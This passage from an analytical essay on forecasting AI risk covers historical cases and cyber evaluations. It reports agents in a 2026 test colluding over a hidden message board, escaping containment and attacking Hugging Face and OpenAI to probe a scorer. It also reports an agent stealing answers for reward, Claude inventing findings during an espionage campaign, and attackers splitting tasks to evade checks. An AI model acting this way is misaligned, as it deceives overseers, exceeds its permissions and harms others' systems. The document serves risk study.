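Even for a single program, it can be too hard to work out whether it will ever stop. One machine with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that claim about prime numbers since 1742. AI agents are vastly larger than this machine. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification, which proves that particular programs behave correctly, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the world. These limits are a good reason not to expect a proof that such a system is safe, but they are a weaker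 objection to forecasting, because a forecaster can make some mistakes and still be useful.

Fox objects to the use of Rice's theorem. The theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's outputs, and Fox argues that intelligence and containment also depend on how the program works. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, however good its answers were. A program that writes a secret into its memory and then erases it gives the same output as a program that never does, but someone watching the memory could read the secret. Fox concludes that the general question is open but suspects that no procedure can decide containment. The objection does not affect the five-step proof about harm, which does not use Rice's theorem.

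If an agent in a combined system may download and run any code, it can run any program, so nobody can certify in advance everything it might do. If the operator restricts the agent to a few fixed actions, the system becomes much simpler, and an assessor may be able to prove a good deal about it. The same mathematical limit applies to builders, so computability theory gives no reason to prefer their judgement to an outsider's.

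### Proving a danger without handing it over

One working design is enough to prove a danger, so an assessor's most convincing evidence may be the design itself. Publishing it would help anyone who wanted to use it. In 2011, Nick Bostrom called such risks information hazards. His definition, which Fox quotes, covers the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm.

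Withholding the details of a dangerous AI system does less good than withholding those of a weapon made of rare materials, because when the components are public, an outline may be nearly the whole design. The researchers who adapted their drug-design program to design toxic molecules in 2021 could have described the change in a sentence. Anyone with a similar program could then have produced a similar list of molecules, though not the toxins themselves.

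If people keep quiet about the dangerous designs they find, outsiders who don't account for this will read too much into the lack of a published one. Suppose that skilled people would find a dangerous design half the time if one existed, but would publish it only one time in five. The public would then have a 10% chance of hearing about a design that exists. If no design is published, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that one exists should lower that estimate to 47%. A reader who assumed that every finder publishes would lower it to 33%.

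In *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that publishing clever new AI algorithms should be illegal. They consider better algorithms just as deadly as better hardware. One paper in 2017 set off the development of today's language models. If another allowed people to train powerful AI on consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to be far more onerous and would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

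Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain who would recognise a dangerous algorithm. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) presented the Transformer mainly as a better way to translate, so a censor would have needed remarkable foresight to stop it. A small test might not have helped, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. Yudkowsky himself had expected little of mixture-of-experts, which DeepSeek-V3 later used.

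If officials banned all new AI algorithms, they would not have to pick out the dangerous ones. They would still have to decide what counts as an AI algorithm, but much of the same mathematics is used in statistics and engineering. The ban would not prevent combinations such as the Zhuhai hacker's, which needed no new algorithm. It would also deprive outside assessors of the papers they use to estimate algorithmic progress, making it harder for them to tell whether the ban was working.

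A narrower remedy is for someone who finds a dangerous design to show it in confidence to a few reviewers, who publish only their verdict. Readers would have to trust the reviewers, whereas anyone can download the Busy Beaver proof and check it. At least one reviewer would need to know enough about building such systems to run the design, and to tell a design that can't work from one that has only been set up badly. None of them would need to be able to invent the design or train the model inside it.

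## What happened when known parts were combined before?

People have made predictions about combining public parts before, and in some cases we know how accurate they were. The five cases below are the fission bomb, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, small armed drones, the 2023 agent AutoGPT, and the AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2025 and 2026. For each, it matters which parts were public, who made the prediction, what they knew about building the system, and whether they were predicting feasibility, timing or harm.

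### The fission bomb

Early in 1939, physicists in several countries read that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, there would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had filed a patent on the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, was alarmed at once, but Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, was not.

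In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky says Fermi expressed 90% confidence that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The source, which Richard Rhodes quotes in his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), is milder. Szilard recalled years later that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it is the chance of dying. Fermi gave this estimate before anyone had measured whether a chain reaction was possible, and the account comes from Szilard, who was arguing against him. Yudkowsky also mentions a later remark by Fermi that fission power was fifty years off, but he says he did not keep the citation, so it is safer not to rely on it.

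Fermi's doubt faded within weeks, as experiments at Columbia University, including some of his own, showed that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons. In March he briefed the US Navy. Szilard later said that both men had wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst and take precautions. Much of their quarrel was about which error would be worse, and knowing more about reactors would not have settled that.

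The best forecast came a year later from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham. They had time to think about uranium partly because British security rules barred people of enemy origin from secret radar work. In March 1940 they wrote a short memorandum arguing that a bomb needed only a small amount of one rare form of uranium, so an aircraft could carry it. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard helped write, had suggested the previous August that a uranium bomb might have to travel by ship.

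Frisch and Peierls greatly underestimated the amount of material needed, but their conclusion still held because the correct amount fitted in an aircraft. They also predicted that radiation would kill people after the blast, that nobody could use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and that the only effective reply to an enemy who had one would be to threaten him with another.

Their government's forecasts of timing and cost were less accurate. According to Margaret Gowing's official history, *Britain and Atomic Energy 1939–1945* (1964), the committee that took up the memorandum reported in July 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It put the cost of a plant to separate the uranium at about £5 million. The first test took place in July 1945. The Americans spent around $2 billion on the whole project, including roughly $500 million on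 their largest separation plant. Niels Bohr had said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb without turning the country into a factory. Edward Teller recalled that Bohr, after seeing the American project, told him the Americans had done that.

A later experiment, the Nth Country Experiment, tried to separate design from manufacture. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, paid a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature. Two of them finished the design after about three person-years of work. Dan Stober reports in *No Experience Necessary* (2003) that the laboratory told them their bomb would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

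The physicists had advantages that the researchers of 1940 lacked. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could describe an experiment on paper and have the laboratory's own experts calculate the result, which spared them years of trial and error. The exercise also let them assume that their country already had the nuclear material. It shows that secrecy about design was a weak barrier by the 1960s, but it provides very little evidence about how many countries could have made the material, which is still the harder step.

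In both 1940 and 1964, people without access to secret work judged feasibility correctly, but none of them was a layman. Frisch had helped to explain fission, and Peierls was a leading theorist. Nobody in 1940 had the knowledge that comes from building a bomb, so the two men were on equal terms with the insiders.

The gap between design and manufacture is smaller for software than for physical weapons. A bomb design can't be used without uranium, but a working scaffold with a downloaded model is already the finished product. An assessor who is reassured by the cost of the Manhattan Project therefore has to ask what the equivalent of the uranium plant would be. Some AI-assisted harms, such as making a pathogen, have a comparable production step, but an attack on a web server may require only enough money for a monthly bill.

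### AlphaGo

Go was the standard example of a game that computers could not play well. In 2014, the strongest programs used tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. They judged a position by quickly playing it out to the end many times. These programs could beat good amateurs but needed a handicap against professionals.

In 2014, two people with very different knowledge of Go programs made similar forecasts. Rémi Coulom had written Crazy Stone, one of the two best programs, and had helped invent the search method that all the programs used. In Alan Levinovitz's *The Mystery of Go* (2014), he guessed that a program would need about ten years to beat a top player, though he said he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), noted that programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year and extrapolated to a win over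 the world champion in about a decade. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four to one. Coulom knew as much about building Go programs as anyone outside DeepMind, but his forecast was no more accurate than Bostrom's extrapolation.

All the main parts were already known. Tree search for Go dated from 2006, reinforcement learning had produced a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s, and gamers had long since paid for the development of fast graphics chips. In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's guess, two groups published neural networks that had learned to predict experts' moves. One of the groups, which included DeepMind researchers, reported that its network could compete with established search programs without searching. Coulom's guess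 of ten years had been fair in May, but anyone who took this result seriously had grounds to shorten it a great deal.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed. The program had a policy network that suggested promising moves, a value network that estimated who was winning, and fast playouts like those of the older programs. The researchers played versions with missing parts against one another and rated each on the Elo scale, where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

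| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Search with playouts only | 1,457 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network only | 1,655 |
| Search with value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Search with policy and value networks | 2,177 |
| Search with policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| All parts | 2,890 |
| Crazy Stone, the best rival program | 1,929 |

Each of the three parts alone made a mediocre Go program that would not have beaten Crazy Stone over a match. Every version with two parts would have beaten it, and the full system was rated nearly a thousand Elo points higher than Crazy Stone.

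However, an assessor who had measured each network paired with playouts could have predicted the full system's rating rather well. Adding the policy network to the playouts-only version gained 959 points, and adding the value network instead gained 620. Adding both gains to the starting rating gives 3,036, which is less than 150 points above the full system's rating. Only DeepMind had a good value network, though, which it had trained on 30 million positions from games the program played against itself. The idea of a value network was public, but nobody outside DeepMind could have measured its effect without building one.

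Extra hardware mattered less than the parts. The version in the table ran on 8 graphics chips. Increasing that to 176 raised the rating by 250 points, about half as much as adding the value network to a version that already had the other parts.

The last forecast before the match was wrong for another reason. Judging from the program's published games against Fan Hui, Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, and many professionals agreed. But DeepMind had spent the five months since those games improving the program, and despite his expertise in Go, Lee couldn't know by how much without information from inside the company.

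### Small armed drones

In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them with a small explosive charge. In the film, unknown attackers use swarms of these drones against politicians and students. The institute made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, who says at the end that it shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have".

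Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He mostly granted the technical claim. He accepted that someone could attach an explosive to a small drone with face recognition, and that governments could do little to stop a terrorist from building a few. But he rejected the scale of the threat. The film's scenario depended on four assumptions he found questionable at best: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that terrorists would get hold of large numbers of them, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He mentioned nets and jamming among the likely defences.

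Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2018). They argued that he had conceded the main point and that armies would want cheap autonomous weapons, whatever they called them. They expected the weapons to spread as other small arms have once factories produced them in bulk, and they thought a treaty had to come before mass production.

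The two sides agreed on feasibility but disagreed about harm, which depended on procurement, smuggling and defence. Russell's knowledge of AI gave him no particular advantage on those subjects. Scharre's knowledge of them led him to ask the right questions, although he did not foresee how far production would go.

During the war with Russia, the Ukrainian government reported making about two million drones in 2024. Most were small craft that a pilot steers through a video link, and many cost less than a laptop. Both armies have also fitted some of their drones with software that keeps tracking a target after jamming cuts the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The airframe, camera, chip and vision software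 were all ordinary products. Combining them made each drone perhaps four or five times as likely to hit, mostly because the software took over when the pilot could no longer steer.

Large coordinated attacks with cheap drones have happened too. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at airfields that held strategic bombers. The operation took a national intelligence service about a year and a half to prepare, which is roughly what Scharre would have expected.

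His scepticism about terrorists and defences has also held up reasonably well. Armed groups in Iraq, Mexico and elsewhere have dropped explosives from commercial drones, but in small numbers. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine hang nets over roads and jam radio links, which reduces losses but does not end them. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had used a Turkish drone able to attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. By the end of 2025, there was no confirmed case of a swarm picking out its victims by face, as in the film's central scene.

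This should not be counted as a win for either side. The film was meant as a warning, to prevent what it shows, and if a treaty or a change of policy had prevented it, the forecast would have looked like a false alarm. No such treaty existed when the factories started up. Russell and his colleagues were most clearly right that armies would buy these weapons by the million, which they predicted before anyone was making them in such numbers.

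### AutoGPT

On 30 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT. The scaffold prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into tasks, carry them out with web searches and files, save notes to a memory, and repeat. Every part was public or for sale. Kokotajlo had sketched a system of this general form two years earlier. Within weeks of its release, AutoGPT was among the most popular projects on GitHub.

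People became alarmed just as quickly. An anonymous user gave a copy of Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and named it ChaosGPT. It searched for powerful weapons, found an article on the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter to a modest audience before getting stuck.

AutoGPT disappointed most people who gave it real work. It repeated steps, forgot what it had tried and wandered off into side tasks. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023), Han Xiao, who ran a search software company, estimated that a small task cost $14.40, assuming 50 steps that each filled GPT-4's short context window at the prices of the time. The program also could not save a successful procedure and reuse it, so the next task cost the full amount again. Unreliability raised the cost further. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, an agent would finish all 50 about once in 200 attempts, so each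 success would cost nearly $2,900.

Before GPT-4's release, the team that later became METR gave the model tools and simple scaffolding and tested whether it could copy itself, acquire money and avoid shutdown. OpenAI reported on 14 March, two weeks before AutoGPT existed, that the model was ineffective at these tasks. The testers acknowledged that they did not have the final version of GPT-4 and had not trained it for the tasks, but their result still predicted AutoGPT's performance better than AutoGPT's popularity did.

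The main change afterwards was in the model. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, use tools and recover from mistakes, all of which AutoGPT had tried to get from GPT-4 through instructions alone. Models' memories also grew and their prices fell. Like AutoGPT, Claude Code, the programming agent that Anthropic released in February 2025, puts a model in a loop with files, commands and notes. People who concluded in the summer of 2023 that AutoGPT was harmless were right, but it was a mistake to conclude that a language model in a loop would never amount to much. The weakness was in the model rather than the overall design, which took about two years to become clear.

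AutoGPT is an awkward case for both sides of the debate over whether to be alarmed. People who were frightened in April 2023 were right about the design but expected the danger too early. If they had persuaded governments to ban scaffolds, the ban would have stopped a lot of harmless tinkering long before there was any danger to prevent. But the people who laughed at ChaosGPT could not say how much better the model would have to be before such a system became dangerous, and few of them went back to check.

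### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from examining a network to attacking it and the choice of which data to take.

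Apart from Claude, the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers use every day, linked through an open standard for connecting models to software. Anthropic describes the group's own programming as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". That programming split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried them out without being given their wider purpose. Checking one request at a time was therefore the wrong test, as is testing only one model in a system that contains several.

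Anthropic had predicted this in general terms. Shortly before, it had written that AI had become useful for real hacking, based on tests of its cyber capabilities. When it announced the case, it said those capabilities had doubled in six months. It had expected the trend to continue but was still surprised by how quickly attackers used the new abilities at scale. So the developer of the central component, which had its own test results and could see its customers' activity, correctly judged that this was feasible but expected it to happen later than it did.

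The only detailed account of the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it recommends for defence and can't see what the group did with other models. But the report does include unflattering details. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

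In a session eight months later, the Zhuhai hacker used the same general design with a Chinese model but failed to break into anything. Unit 42 recovered no evidence of human approval after the first instruction. The state group had better staff, a better model for the purpose and people at the points where judgement mattered. An assessor who saw only the two lists of parts would have struggled to predict which system would work.

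### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, with its models' usual safeguards off, when agents that it meant to keep apart found one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they then turned back towards OpenAI's own network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets.

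METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer for their test worked. Early accounts had said they wanted the answers, but within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the attack could not have improved any score.

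Most of what the agents used was public: an ordinary commercial program for storing software packages, passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, free web services, and attack code for a recently disclosed flaw in Linux. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws. The model behind most of the activity was not public, so an outsider could not have examined the most important component. OpenAI calls this model an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon.

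METR judges that the agents, sharing a message board, reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making any one of them. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that some agent makes all three is about 1 in 830,000. If they share what they find, each discovery can come from a different agent. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%. Copies of one model have similar blind spots, which would lower the 34% figure, but sharing would still greatly raise the chance of success, and testing agents one at a time could not have revealed that.

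Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own task because the result would help the rest. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, calling it unethical. The agents often worked inefficiently, duplicating work, ignoring requests to pause and getting in each other's way. They never found a general method of fooling the scorer in the period that METR studied.

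Nobody assigned these roles or connected these agents, so nobody had listed the combination beforehand. An outside assessor with a complete inventory of the test environment would have recorded tens of thousands of setups, each with a model, a sealed machine and a store of software packages. Tomašev and colleagues had warned the previous year that a network of agents might do what no single member could, but they meant agents that businesses connect on purpose.

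#### Who had warned of it

The nearest thing to a public forecast is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

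This forecast was good on feasibility and fair on timing. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but they coordinated for days without the people responsible for security knowing. As METR would have expected, the coordination ended once humans intervened. The report's summary does not mention agents attacking other companies. The four companies had also shown METR's staff unreleased models and internal information, so the forecast is little evidence of how well a complete outsider could have predicted this.

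Other warnings are harder to weigh. The Stack relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned beforehand that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, after tests in which models escaped their environments and attempted real damage. Security specialists told Axios in August that agents leaving their test environments was nothing new, though this is easier to say after the incident. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that they were surprised the companies lacked the controls to see it happening. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up, which would have misled almost anybody. The record of safe tests partly reflected those models' lack of persistence, and OpenAI had since trained more persistent ones.

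#### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had better evidence than any outsider and acted on it late. Its two reports give the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it could not complete tries, and fails, to reach the internet through the package store |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees both this and the message board |
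| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings the store down, and the security team finds that they have administrator control |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects its own data |
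| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own agents |

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion by then with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this monitoring uses language models to sort security alerts.

No new fact about AI was needed on 5 July. One team had seen the message board in May, but a different team responded to the outage, and the leaders who dealt with it did not know of the board or did not grasp its importance. They fixed the flaw they could see, which was a sensible software repair from a security engineer's point of view. But the agents still had a habit of looking for workarounds, which OpenAI's training had probably strengthened. In one training run, for instance, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where its examiners kept the original, copied it and received full reward.

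The test itself made matters worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were impossible because the flaw the agent was given could not be exploited. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks usually just worked on them. A list of the broken tasks would have helped a forecaster predict trouble more than the model's scores.

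OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident with this behaviour in mind, so the claim does not show what the monitors it had in early July would have caught. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents at several organisations that had different causes, though in his view nobody was watching in any of them.

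OpenAI's later measurements suggest that the danger lay only partly in the model. The rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT. A forecaster who had studied GPT-5.6 Sol only as a product would have seen a much less aggressive system than the one in the test, and would have been wrong about July despite judging the product correctly.

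### How much five cases can support

Set side by side, the cases show that people were better at feasibility than at the other two forecasts.

| Case | Feasibility | Timing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | Frisch and Peierls were right | The British committee was about a year and a half too early | Frisch and Peierls were right about radiation and civilian deaths |
| AlphaGo | Coulom and Bostrom took it for granted | Both said ten years, and it took about two | None forecast |
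| Armed drones | Russell and Scharre agreed, and were right | Neither gave a firm date | Russell was right about mass production, and Scharre about terrorists so far |
| AutoGPT | Testers rightly found GPT-4 too weak | The alarm came about two years too early | The alarm was wrong in 2023 |
| Espionage campaign | Anthropic was right | Anthropic expected it later | Anthropic expected growing use by attackers |
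| Hugging Face intrusion | METR was broadly right | METR expected a growing risk within months | METR's summary did not mention attacks on other companies |

The timing errors went in both directions, so no fixed correction would have helped in both cases. The British committee of 1941 expected the work to take two and a half years, but it took four because manufacturing was harder than it looked. Coulom allowed ten years for something that took two, because a better component arrived within months. It may be more useful to ask which kind of obstacle remains, since factories tend to take longer than their planners expect and software components can improve within months.

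A single case can refute a claim that something never happens, and the case of Frisch and Peierls refutes the claim that nobody outside a secret project can judge its feasibility. Coulom's case shows that an excellent builder can be no better at predicting timing than a philosopher extrapolating a trend. OpenAI's case shows that a developer can have the decisive evidence for weeks without recognising it. AutoGPT is a reason not to treat the failure of one version as proof that a design is harmless.

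We can't estimate from these cases how often such predictions come true. People remember Szilard because the bomb was built, but nobody keeps a list of the physicists who raised alarms about things that never worked. Suppose outsiders had made 200 predictions that some combination of known parts would prove dangerous, and 10 came true. Anyone who picked four famous successes and one famous failure would see a success rate of 80%, when the true rate was 5%. Selection could also make predictions look less accurate than they were, because heeding a warning may prevent the event that would have made people remember it.

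We also chose the parts in these examples with hindsight, and choosing them is the hardest step. In May 2014, tree search, neural networks and graphics chips were among hundreds of published methods, most of which would have added nothing to a Go program. It is easy to see that they belonged together now that AlphaGo has won. The same goes for a package store in a test environment in June 2026. To find out how often such judgements are right, we would need forecasts that people wrote down before they knew the outcome, including all the ones that failed.

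## How can a whole system be tested, rather than its parts?

An assessor who judges a finished system by what it does can skip the hardest step in forecasting, which is choosing the parts. If she watches an agent take over a network, she doesn't need to know why its scaffold works. She still needs a realistic network and some idea of what a failure would mean. If nobody can safely stage the harm, she can list the steps that lead to it and estimate each one.

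### Threat-path models

A threat path is the sequence of steps that must all succeed for a particular harm to occur. To model one, an assessor estimates the chance of each step with and without AI, assuming each time that the earlier steps have succeeded, and multiplies. Suppose a harm takes four steps:

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% |
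| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| All four | 0.8% | 4.3% |

AI makes an attempt 5.4 times as likely to succeed, entirely by improving steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is now the bottleneck, because only 10% of attempts would succeed even if AI made every other step certain. If a later model raised the success rate of step 3 to 20%, the overall rate would double to 8.6%, whereas making step 4 certain would raise it only to 5.4%. The assessor therefore knows to test the ability needed for step 3 next.

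The number of attempts matters too. If 100 attackers each try five times a year without AI, and 0.8% of attempts succeed, there are 4 successes. If AI attracts 50 more attackers, lets everyone try twice as often and raises the success rate to about 4.3%, there are about 65 successes, or 16 times as many.

Overlooking a route can make the result too low, as in the ten-step forecast for 2043. Suppose step 3 had a second, independent route that also worked 10% of the time. An attacker who could try both routes would complete the step 19% of the time, but an attacker who had to choose one would still have a 10% chance.

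### A published model of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine threat-path models, with attackers ranging from hobbyists who send fraudulent emails to leading states that spy on defence companies. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They split attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts intruders' actions into 14 categories, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. Their figures for a world without AI came from governments, police, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before attackers used AI widely.

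To estimate the effect of AI, they asked cybersecurity experts to translate benchmark results into these factors. An expert would read a task that an AI could solve, such as exploiting a real software flaw, and estimate how often a criminal gang with that AI would complete each step of an attack. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part. These nine gave best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed them in a workshop led by superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments), and then estimated again.

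One scenario, in which a gang steals and locks a small company's data for ransom, required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different kinds of expert, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from all the ranges many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

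With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the hobbyists' fraudulent emails. No single factor drove the increase. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools would hinder such attackers, but part of the fall is probably an artefact. Where the original range had a long tail of very costly attacks, the model's range was often narrower and more symmetrical, which lowers the average.

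The lists of steps are more trustworthy than the totals. For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. They roughly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities, such as how many new attackers AI would attract. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), from a workshop on the subject, describes only a small number of publications as a foundation for such methods.

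The nine experts had to judge what solving a benchmark task would mean for a working criminal, which few people have had a chance to observe. None of them had to build an agent.

### A 32-step attack from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an AI attempt a simulated cyberattack instead of asking experts how it would do. One of its ranges, or simulated networks for practising attacks, is The Last Ones, which represents a company's network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the full attack takes 32 steps, and a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

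The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database by exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as running in a simple ReAct scaffold with a standard set of hacking tools. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. It also gives results for a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

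| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to rank these models precisely. A model that finishes 3 runs in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The count for GPT-5.5 has also changed from the 2 in 10 reported earlier in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

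Nobody could have predicted these results from tests of single skills. The April version of Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises, which each require breaking into one prepared system. If every step of The Last Ones were as hard as those exercises, and success at each step were independent of the others, the model would have finished about one run in 24,000, but most of the steps are presumably much easier.

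Partial progress is also a poor predictor of whether a model will finish. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, but it never finished a run. If all the steps were equally difficult, a model with that average would finish about one run in five, and would have roughly a 9% chance of finishing none through bad luck. The other likely explanation is that a few late steps are much harder than the rest.

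By the summer, The Last Ones was close to useless for comparing the best models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, and that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, about seven months behind the leaders.

The range leaves out much of what protects a real company. Nobody watches the network or responds to the intrusion, there are no defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems once it had network access.

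A failed test can also mislead. The April version of Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment. The result showed almost nothing about whether the model could sabotage a plant. To find out, a tester would have to start some runs past the office computers.

### A network with no planted way in

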